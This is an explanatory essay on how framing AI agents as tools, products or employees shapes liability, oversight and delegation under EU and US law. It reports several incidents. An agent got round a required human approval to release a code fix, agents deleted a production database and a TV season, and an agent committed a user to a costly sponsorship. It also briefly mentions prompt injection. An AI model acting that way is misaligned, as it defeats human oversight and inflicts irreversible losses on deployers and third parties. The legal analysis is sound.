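# How metaphors for AI agents shape liability, oversight and delegation rules

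## What AI agents are and how metaphors enter the law

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions with limited human direction. Businesses use AI agents to write code, answer customers, schedule meetings and buy goods. Most of the law that applies when an AI agent causes harm is older than the software and deals with people, companies, goods and animals. Lawyers and legislators therefore tend to use metaphors, describing an AI agent as a tool, an employee, an animal, a legal agent (a person with legal power to act for someone else) or an actor in its own right. Each framing brings existing rules about who pays for harm, who must supervise and who may authorise what. The name "AI agent" adds confusion, because calling software an agent does not make it a legal agent.

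### What is new about the software

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used systems, included only systems with four properties, without offering them as a general definition. The system must do most of a task without continuous input from a person. It must break a broad objective into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. In a tool call, the model uses an outside program, for example to query a database or search the web. The system must also have write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as describe them. Finally, it must handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

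Write access probably matters most for liability. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and then decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference may find that it has compared the airlines, entered the payment details and bought the ticket. A person can catch a mistake in the email before it causes harm, but there may be no human decision between the instruction to the agent and the purchase. The agent's path to the purchase is also longer and harder to reconstruct afterwards.

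Older programs also acted with nobody watching. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case of 2020, a market maker's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault at the exchange, and the court held the contracts binding. One issue was whether the seller had known of the mistake, and the majority answered it by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That makes sense for a deterministic program, whose programmer has fixed its responses in advance. It is much harder to apply to an agent that may do things no programmer or user ever contemplated, a difficulty that IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) leaves open. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its paper summarises the discussions of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.)

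One member of that group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code but needed approval to release it from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the rule and released the fix. Other incidents have done far more damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also hurt the platform's customers, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give the agent access to the live system at all. In October an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026).

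### The parties

Four parties recur in these disputes. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. The user instructs the agent, and may be the deployer, a member of the deployer's staff or a customer. The injured outsider suffers a loss without having chosen to use the agent.

Real supply chains involve more companies. IMDA's paper distinguishes between those that supply the model, the tools, the building platform and the finished agent, and notes that one company can fill several of these roles. A model developer can shape the agent's basic behaviour but knows little about how people will eventually use it, while a deployer knows the use but has little control over the model.

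The outsider usually knows the least. Staufer and colleagues tried to complete 240 safety-related entries for their 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the entries. The AI agent itself does not belong on the list of parties. *Operational Agency*, a 2026 proposal for tracing blame through AI systems, starts from the position that current law treats an AI as property, and so has to look for a human or corporate defendant behind the AI.

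### A restocking order that goes wrong

Suppose a small firm tells its purchasing agent to spend up to $5,000 on restocking. The agent misreads a supplier's page and orders $40,000 of goods. It then deletes a third company's records in a shared inventory system, and that company loses $100,000.

The firm is the deployer and, because it gave the instruction, also the user. Another company developed the agent. The supplier has received an order and expects payment. The third company had no dealings with the firm's agent before its own records disappeared. There are therefore two disputes, one over a bargain the firm does not want and one over damage to the third company, and they may have different outcomes.

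Several facts remain open, and the outcome under most framings turns on them:

- Earlier errors. Had the agent misread a page, overspent or touched other companies' records before, and did anyone at the firm notice?
- Warnings. Did the developer tell the firm that the agent might exceed its instructions, and did it do so in language that a small business would understand?
- Access settings. Was the $5,000 only a phrase in the instruction, or also a hard cap on what the agent could spend? Did a person have to approve large orders? Who gave the agent the power to delete records that were not the firm's own: the firm, the developer through its default settings, or the operator of the shared system?
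- The supplier's knowledge. Had the firm ever told the supplier about a spending limit, or paid for an order of this size before?

A clean record would help the firm, though perhaps less than it once did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers already know, or ought to know, that agents can cause such harm, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. If a court agreed, it would not help the firm much to show that its own agent had never deleted anything before. The argument is weaker for a five-person business than for a software company, because what a firm "ought to know" depends on whether it could be expected to follow reports of such incidents.

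### Three questions and the routes to liability

Liability, oversight and delegation are separate questions, although people often use a single framing to answer all three. Liability rules determine who pays for a loss after it happens. Oversight rules determine who must check, monitor and approve what the agent does while it is working. Delegation rules determine who may authorise the agent, what it has permission to do and whom its actions bind.

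A case that Yao discusses shows why it helps to separate questions of liability, oversight and delegation. In 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had plainly authorised the outreach, but he may not have authorised a sponsorship. Whether he should have been awake, or should have set the agent to wait for his approval, is a separate question.

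The $40,000 order raises the same problem. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. The deployer will reply that anything above $5,000 was outside that scope, but the supplier never saw the instruction setting the limit.

Contract law deals with the order, but it is of little use to the third company because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Anyone else needs one of the legal routes that follow.

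Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss which was not too remote. Much depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts generally require the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. IMDA's paper gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it might never have imagined the theft, but it could certainly have imagined that a trading agent would lose people money. The third company would similarly argue that damage to shared records was a foreseeable type of harm, however odd it was for a restocking job to cause it. Some members of the Singapore group went further and suggested that unpredictable behaviour is now a known trait of agents, so everyone who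 builds or uses one has foreseen it. Taken literally, that would make almost any harm caused by an agent foreseeable.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without any finding of fault. Such rules spare claimants from proving fault, the hardest part of their case. They also make a careful defendant pay as much as a reckless one, so legislators and judges usually confine them to particular dangers.

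Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. In the standard case, an employer must pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee carefully.

Product liability falls on makers and sellers of defective products. The claimant must prove a defect and a resulting loss, but in most modern systems need not prove that the maker was careless. Countries differ in how far they apply these rules to software. Singapore's rules are narrow and, in the working group's view, do not cover losses arising from AI.

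Lawyers in two common-law jurisdictions have recently concluded that existing routes to liability are mostly adequate. Most of the Singapore group thought that contract and negligence could handle many cases, though the law would need some adaptation and proof would be a serious practical problem. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues statements on English law, considered similar questions in 2026, including the issues 5RB lists: vicarious liability, causation and negligent misstatement. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but lawyers still need to describe what an AI agent is, because product liability requires a product and vicarious liability requires someone who committed the wrong.

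### Metaphor, analogy, category and fiction

Descriptions enter legal argument in several forms, which differ in how much work they do.

A metaphor is an implied comparison between unlike things. "Artificial intelligence" is an example. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) notes that the term uses a human quality to describe a machine. A metaphor has no legal force of its own, and people can use one without noticing that they are making a comparison.

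An analogy is a comparison that somebody argues for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes it from precedent. A court follows a precedent because the two cases are the same in the relevant respects, and follows an analogy because they are similar. For example, some members of the Singapore group found the escape in *Rylands* a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour. Others objected that the rule concerns dangerous things and were wary of calling agents dangerous. An opponent can always contest an analogy like this, by pointing to a difference and arguing that the court should give it weight.

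Whether a precedent applies to a new case depends largely on how broadly the earlier case is described. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a famous case in which a woman fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable to her although she had no contract with it. A later court could read the decision as one about beverages, about consumables, or about any article that can injure people if its maker is careless. Similarly, the purchasing agent can accurately be described as a program that fills in order forms or as something that buys on a firm's behalf, and each description leads to different precedents.

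A legal category is a class defined by a legislature or court, with legal consequences for everything in it. The European Union's AI Act defines the category "AI system" as covering machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs. The Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an AI agent meets every element of the definition of "AI system", so the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents without anyone having to compare them to something else.

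A legal fiction is a statement that courts treat as true, knowing it may be false, to reach a particular result. Under the doctrine of constructive notice, for example, a person counts as knowing about a properly recorded deed even if that person never looked at the records. Unlike an analogy, a fiction can be used without persuading anyone that it is accurate, so supporters of treating software as if it were a person can concede every difference between the two and still want the rule.

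### Where a framing can take hold

Descriptions of a technology can affect how it is treated long before a case reaches court. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI and identifies five stages at which analogies can have this effect. It sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what its side effects are. Tool, animal and legal entity are listed under how people relate to AI. "Agent" is listed under how AI works, with a note about incentives and principal-agent problems. The review has no separate entry for "employee"; the closest are "labor substitute" and "slave". Research on the agent label has remained thin since then. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of mainly 2025 studies, found no detailed analysis of it.

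The first of the five stages is innovation. On one account that Maas cites, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, philosophers' hostility to comparisons between people and machines meant that computers were treated as "tools to think with", and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Metaphors could also affect how a purchasing agent is designed. A developer who thinks of the agent as a junior buyer may give it an account and a spending allowance, while one who thinks of it as a calculator may make the user confirm each order. By the time a judge hears about the $40,000, the developer's choice of metaphor would already have determined some of the access settings on which the case depends.

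Framings then affect who studies a technology and what they look for. In a 2025 paper on radiology, summarised by Making Science Public, Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that words such as "assistant" and "ally" let responsibility shift away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it there. The paper makes an ethical argument about language and does not measure what radiologists or courts do.

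At the third stage, framing helps determine whether an issue reaches the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who stressed the gruesome injuries caused by blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines helped win bans on them, but the same approach has been less effective against "killer robots". The fourth stage is policymaking, where the label influences which instruments officials consider. Those who call AI systems products will naturally think of product safety law. Maas warns that this law can miss both risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms.

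Metaphors reach legislation and court judgments last. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, the plaintiffs called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics instead compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy. The collage comparison supports a finding of infringement, while the inspector comparison supports fair use or suggests that no copyright question arises. International lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animal combatants, and these comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether the weapons are legal.

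It is unclear how much the framings affected the outcomes in these examples. Most of the examples are histories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a label from everything else that was going on. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, for instance, differ in their military value as well as in how campaigners talk about them. The review makes a good case that framings can enter at all five stages, but it is much less informative about how often they change the result.

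Careful drafting does not keep metaphors out of the law. Courts in many jurisdictions give statutory words their ordinary meaning, which may not be the meaning experts intended, and a definition can stop serving its purpose as the technology changes. Once other rules and investments depend on the wording, it may be hard to change, a problem known as path dependence. One of Maas's examples of a failed definition comes from the Outer Space Treaty, which covered nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could position such weapons in space without technically putting them into orbit.

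## The AI agent as a tool or product

The simplest way to describe an AI agent is as an object that people make, sell and use. Treating it as a tool puts losses on its user, as when a carpenter drops a hammer on someone's foot and the injured person sues the carpenter. Treating it as a product puts losses on its maker, as when the hammer's head flies off in ordinary use and the injured person sues the manufacturer. If a careless user and a defective hammer both contribute to an accident, an injured bystander may be able to sue both the user and the maker.

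Developers have an interest in classifying an AI agent as a tool, while deployers would rather classify it as a product. JPMorgan, for example, leaves the losses made by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Delegation works the same way under both framings. Neither a tool nor a product has any authority, so what the software does through a firm's account counts as the firm's act. Contract statutes treat "electronic agents" in roughly the same way.

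### Careless users

A person who uses a tool must take reasonable care not to hurt others with it. For AI agents, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent before deploying it, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The firm also expects the standard to rise, so that running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may seem reasonable today but negligent once better practices become common.

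The comparison with hand tools fits less well once an agent has write access. A carpenter can watch the saw, but an agent's user may only see a log after the agent has acted. The user does control the set-up: which accounts to connect, how much the agent can spend and which actions need approval. Getting these wrong is a familiar kind of carelessness, even if the agent's particular mistake was unexpected.

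### Software as a product in EU law

The product framing appears most clearly in the European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853). It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers liable without fault but left unclear whether software was a product. The new definition of "product" includes software, and the explanatory recitals that precede the binding articles specifically mention AI systems. The directive covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud.

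The rules do not treat information as a product, so they do not cover the content of an e-book. This could make claims about chatbots harder, because their output is mostly information. It should matter less for agents with write access, because when an agent deletes a file, the running software itself causes the damage. The rules also exclude free and open-source software unless somebody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

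Anyone who develops a product is its manufacturer, and so is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. A company that builds an agent on another company's model would be the manufacturer of the agent, while the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent, does so outside the original maker's control, and then supplies the agent or puts it into service.

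Ordinary users of AI tools are not manufacturers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post by someone who builds small software tools, gives the example of a tax adviser who prepares client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser puts no product on the market and is responsible for errors in the letters under the existing rules. Januschewsky takes the same view of home-made tools that never leave the business. That seems less certain, because under the Directive a manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of a product can count as putting it into service. A firm that built its own purchasing agent might therefore be a manufacturer, while a firm that subscribed to one would not.

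A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. Because the test concerns safety rather than usefulness, an agent that books the wrong hotel is probably not defective in this sense.

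One recital of the Directive comes close to describing AI agents. It states that a company that builds a product capable of unpredicted behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The claimant must still prove a defect, because the articles require it and a recital cannot override them. Read alone, the recital would make developers liable for almost any harm from unpredicted behavior.

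A court will take warnings, labels and instructions into account, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that the agent may make mistakes would do little to protect a developer whose agent could delete other people's files by default. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The rules on updates probably matter most for cloud-hosted software. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer of a cloud-hosted agent usually has that ability for as long as the service runs, so it would be liable if a change of model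 made the agent dangerous in its second year on the market. The rules do not require updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous agent unrepaired risks having to pay damages. A customer who negligently fails to install an update may recover less, or nothing.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may invoke it for strange behaviour by agents, although each published incident makes the defence harder to use. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws.

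### Proof and recoverable losses

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With an AI agent, most of the evidence will be in the developer's hands. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure, and the court can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

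- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a duty to log its own operation; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

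These rules are generous to claimants, but only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from one of the listed kinds of damage). If a defective agent wiped someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them unless a free backup existed, but a company could not claim for a wiped sales ledger. ActuIA similarly concludes that businesses that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The PocketOS deletion and the unwanted Davos sponsorship would both fall outside the rules.

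### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU member states must have their own laws in place by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. Reed Smith explains that a recent correction moved this date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An agent launched earlier could still come under the new rules if a later update substantially modified it, because the law treats a substantially modified product as new.

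Many states are going to be late. With fewer than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. Another seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which Nicolas (2026) describes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. Januschewsky reports that Austria had only a ministerial draft on 4 December. Delay matters because a claimant ordinarily cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. States also differ on substance, with Finland and Sweden proposing a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing proof. It is unclear whether EU law allows that.

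A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the people whom these rules leave out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including through a presumption of causation. It would have covered any type of victim, including companies. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Businesses that lose money or data through someone else's agent therefore have to rely on ordinary national law, without special help in proving their claims.

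Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative and the manufacturer would be expected to pay for. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The charger comparison is a good argument for no-fault liability to consumers, which the EU has already adopted. It is less helpful for van Sparrentak's proposal to extend liability to testing and development. Developers can cause harm with agents they have not released, but under the EU's 2024 liability rules a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

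### American courts and bills

The United States has no equivalent statute, and its product liability law developed around physical goods. Courts have had to decide whether that law applies to AI software, which is a separate question from whether software counts as goods under sales law.

The best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI companion app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeal court could review the ruling. Other judges may follow or ignore this early decision.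 Its distinction between app and expression resembles the EU's distinction between software and information, and should be easier to apply to a purchasing agent that deletes records, since deletion is hard to describe as expression.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a related theory, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable without meaningful safeguards, especially for children. Frankfurt Kurnit sees such claims partly as an effort to avoid Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. The firm expects claimants to argue that an agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. A claimant might also argue that the vendor failed to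 warn deployers that the agent could enter other companies' systems.

American law traditionally separates design defects, which affect every unit, from manufacturing defects, where a unit departs from its intended design. Claimants usually find manufacturing defects easier to prove, because they need not show that a better design existed. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants, but bad data normally affects every copy of a model, which makes it look more like a design defect. Herbosch accepts that the traditional distinction does not fit AI neatly.

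The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill has not become law. A year after its introduction, Senate negotiators were still debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

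Newer bills focus more on who should be liable for an agent's actions and rely less on the word "product". Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

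### Who checks the agent

Each framing implies a different kind of oversight. If the agent is a product, its maker should test it before sale, including with other software it will probably interact with, and monitor it for as long as the maker can issue updates. If the agent is a tool, the user should verify its output and keep it within sensible limits. Vendors have reason to emphasise the user's duty, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects their contracts to make "human-in-the-loop" oversight a condition of use.

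Such clauses could leave each side relying on the other. The vendor assumes that the customer approves every important action, while the customer bought the agent to avoid doing so. EU law partly addresses this because it counts some kinds of misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. By the same reasoning, a developer whose only safeguard is a stream of approval requests should expect people to click through them. A contract between the vendor and the customer also doesn't change the rights of third parties.

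### The restocking order

Under the tool framing, the firm ordered $40,000 of goods through its own software. The supplier can probably hold the firm to the order unless the supplier knew of the mistake. The firm would then try to recover its loss from the developer. The new EU rules do not help the firm, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. Many American courts also refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss. The firm would therefore have to rely on its contract with the developer, which the developer probably wrote.

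The third company's $100,000 loss is outside the EU rules as well, since it is a business that lost business data. In the United States it would have to persuade a court that deleting records damages property. Its more promising claim is in negligence, and the access settings largely determine whom to sue:

- If the firm gave the agent power to delete other companies' records, or switched off an approval step, the firm looks careless.
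- If that power came with the developer's default settings, the claim against the developer is stronger. A restocking agent has little need to delete anybody's records, so a safer design was cheap.
- If every account on the shared system could delete everything, the operator of that system is an obvious defendant.

The firm would have a poor defence if it had seen its agent touch other companies' records and kept using it, as would the developer if it had heard the same complaint from other customers. A clear warning would help the developer more in negligence than under the EU's no-fault rules, because in negligence a warning can be part of taking reasonable care. If the developer had offered a hard spending cap and the firm had ignored it, the firm would have a weaker case for passing on the cost of the order, though the cap would not have prevented the deletion of the records.

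A five-person firm may not have $100,000. Under the tool framing, the third company could then have a good claim but recover very little, so the third company's lawyers would have good reason to describe the agent as a product.

### When nobody chose the harmful step

Critics object that an agent's harmful action may be neither a defect nor the user's choice. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* cites a safety audit of OpenClaw, a widely used agent that people run on their own computers. The audit found that OpenClaw misunderstood what users intended and was open to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads), and that one failure could lead to others. The paper argues that existing product liability law cannot adequately deal with these problems. It proposes strict liability for the most capable agents, compulsory logs of their actions and capital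 requirements modelled on banking rules.

The usual reply is that people chose the agent's design and access settings, even if they did not choose the particular step it took. This is persuasive for much of what the audit found. The Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when an outsider exploits a weakness in a defective product, so a developer could not blame prompt injection entirely on the attacker. Courts must also consider how a product interacts with other products, which covers at least some cascades. As for misunderstandings, the purchasing agent misread a page by accident, but someone chose settings that let such a mistake lead to a $40,000 order without anyone's approval.

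Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish some ground of liability.

Treating an AI agent as a tool or product can leave an injured outsider without compensation. Suppose that a developer has tested its agent thoroughly and a user has set tight limits, but the agent still deletes the wrong record once in a million tasks, using a permission it needs for the job. The developer may have provided all the safety that the public can expect, and the user may have taken reasonable care. In that case, neither would have to pay, and the outsider would bear the loss. Herbosch is right that tort law already handles other kinds of uncertainty, such as whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery, but it sometimes resolves that uncertainty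 against the claimant.

How often this would happen depends on how much safety people can expect of an agent, which courts have barely begun to decide. Nicolas expects the first German judgments under the new law to clarify when a software error gives rise to a claim. The gap should be small for incidents like the PocketOS deletion, where somebody had given an agent access to a live database. It would grow as developers and users became more careful, because a larger share of the remaining accidents would be nobody's fault.

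## The AI agent as an employee

Vicarious liability would make the deployer of an AI agent pay for the agent's mistakes, as an employer pays for a clerk's. This would help victims whom tool and product law can leave uncompensated when everyone involved has been careful. The main difficulty is that the rule applies only when an employee has done something wrong, and it is not obvious that software can do wrong.

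### When an employer pays

Lawyers often call an employer's vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The claimant must show that the employee committed a wrong within the scope of employment. In *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C*, Judge Panella (2021) sets out Pennsylvania's scope test. The conduct must be the kind of work the employer hired the person to do. It must happen substantially within the authorised time and place, and the employee must intend it at least partly to serve the employer. If the employee deliberately used force, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it.

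An employer can be liable even when an employee disobeys an instruction. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The company still had to pay because he was doing the work it employed him to do, though he did it badly. The employer is generally not liable when an employee leaves the job for private purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called a "frolic of his own". A delivery driver who takes the van across the country to visit a friend is on a frolic, but one who stops for a sandwich probably is not.

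Some courts give less weight to an employee's motive. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor on his way back to his ship opened the valves of the drydock that held it. This did not serve his employer, the US government, but the court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of its activity.

A business is not normally liable for harm caused by an independent contractor, such as a courier company it pays to deliver a parcel. The main difference is that an employer can direct how an employee does the work, while a contractor promises a result and decides how to achieve it. An AI agent looks rather like a contractor on this test, because the deployer states a goal and the agent selects the steps. But a contractor is usually a separate business with its own assets and insurance, so the victim has someone else to sue,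 whereas an AI agent has no assets or insurance. A deployer that rents an agent as an online service can argue more convincingly that the vendor is the contractor and the agent works for the vendor.

### The employer's own carelessness

Employers can also be liable for their own negligence in hiring, training or supervising staff, or in giving them something dangerous to use. Such a claim can succeed even if the employee was off duty. But the claimant has to show that the employer failed to take reasonable care and that taking it would have prevented the harm.

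*Spencer* involved both kinds of claim. A Philadelphia labour union gave one of its employees, Tina Johnson, a car because its staff might have to drive to a work site at any hour. In October 2014 her husband, who was drunk and had no valid licence, moved the car and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, causing permanent brain injuries. The union had checked that Johnson had a licence but had done no background check of its own. It had no written policy on who could drive its cars, and it tracked their use through time sheets and mileage logs. Spencer's sister testified that she saw the husband driving the car "all the time". The union's manager told a lawyer that the union wouldn't know if somebody other than an employee was driving.

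A deployer of AI agents can make mistakes similar to a negligent employer's, such as choosing an agent without testing it or keeping logs that nobody reads. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that people should be liable for negligently employing a badly trained program, as they are for failing to train or supervise human agents. Here the employee framing adds little to the tool framing, under which a careless user is already liable. Vicarious liability would change the outcome, because it does not depend on the deployer's carelessness.

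### Adding the employee's share

The jury in *Spencer* found all three defendants negligent and awarded about $12.98 million. It assigned 36% of the fault to the husband, 19% to Johnson and 45% to the union. Under a Pennsylvania statute, a defendant normally pays only its own share, but one that bears at least 60% of the liability can be made to pay the whole award. The trial judge therefore limited the union's liability to 45% of the award. The appeal court added Johnson's share to the union's, which brought the total to 64% and made the union liable for the whole award.

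| Treatment of Johnson's 19% | Union's share | Most the union must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 45% | $5.84 million |
| Added to the union's share, with no threshold | 64% | $8.31 million |
| Added to the union's share, with the 60% threshold | 64% | $12.98 million |

Lawyers call this imputation. Here it more than doubled what the union owed, and most of the increase was the share of a man who had never worked for the union.

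The case is a better guide to the arithmetic of liability than to scope of employment. Panella accepted that Johnson had driven to her mother's house for a family visit, which was not union work and did not serve the union. But she was on call around the clock and had to keep the car nearby, so a jury could have found that she was acting within the scope of her job. Nobody knows whether this jury did, because the verdict form did not include the question. The court resolved the doubt against the union, which could have asked for the question to be included. As an alternative ground, the court said the statute does not apply when the victim is blameless. On that reading, the union would have owed the full amount even without Johnson's fault being imputed to it. Tort Talk's *Corrected Link to Fair Share Act Decision by the Pennsylvania Superior Court* (2021) reports that the parties settled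 before any further appeal.

An employee's fault can be imputed to an employer, but an American jury cannot assign fault to software. To test where the blame goes instead, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors descriptions of harm involving generative AI, including one about lost business data, and initially let them assign part of the fault to the AI system. About a third did so at least once. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally bear fault and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company offering the system. Much of this shift came from everyone else's percentage rising in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or user received more than a proportional increase would explain.

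An employer takes on a human employee's whole share of the blame, however jurors would otherwise have assigned it. An equivalent rule for AI agents would prevent the victim from losing compensation because jurors had no one else to blame.

### Lior's case for extending the rule

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues in detail for applying *respondeat superior* to AI. Lior thinks lawyers will inevitably use analogies for new technology and should choose among them according to the liability rule's purpose. Lior argues that people use AI systems as instruments for their own benefit and, in doing so, impose risks on others. The system is "judgment-proof", like an employee with no money, because it cannot pay for the harm. The victim usually cannot do much to avoid the accident. The human principal should pay because they can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to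 use the system.

Probably the best reason to prefer this rule to negligence is its effect on how much deployers use the agent. Under negligence, a deployer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to worry about them, even if it runs the agent a million times a day. Under this rule it pays for all of them, so it has a reason to run the agent only where the benefits exceed the full cost, including accidents.

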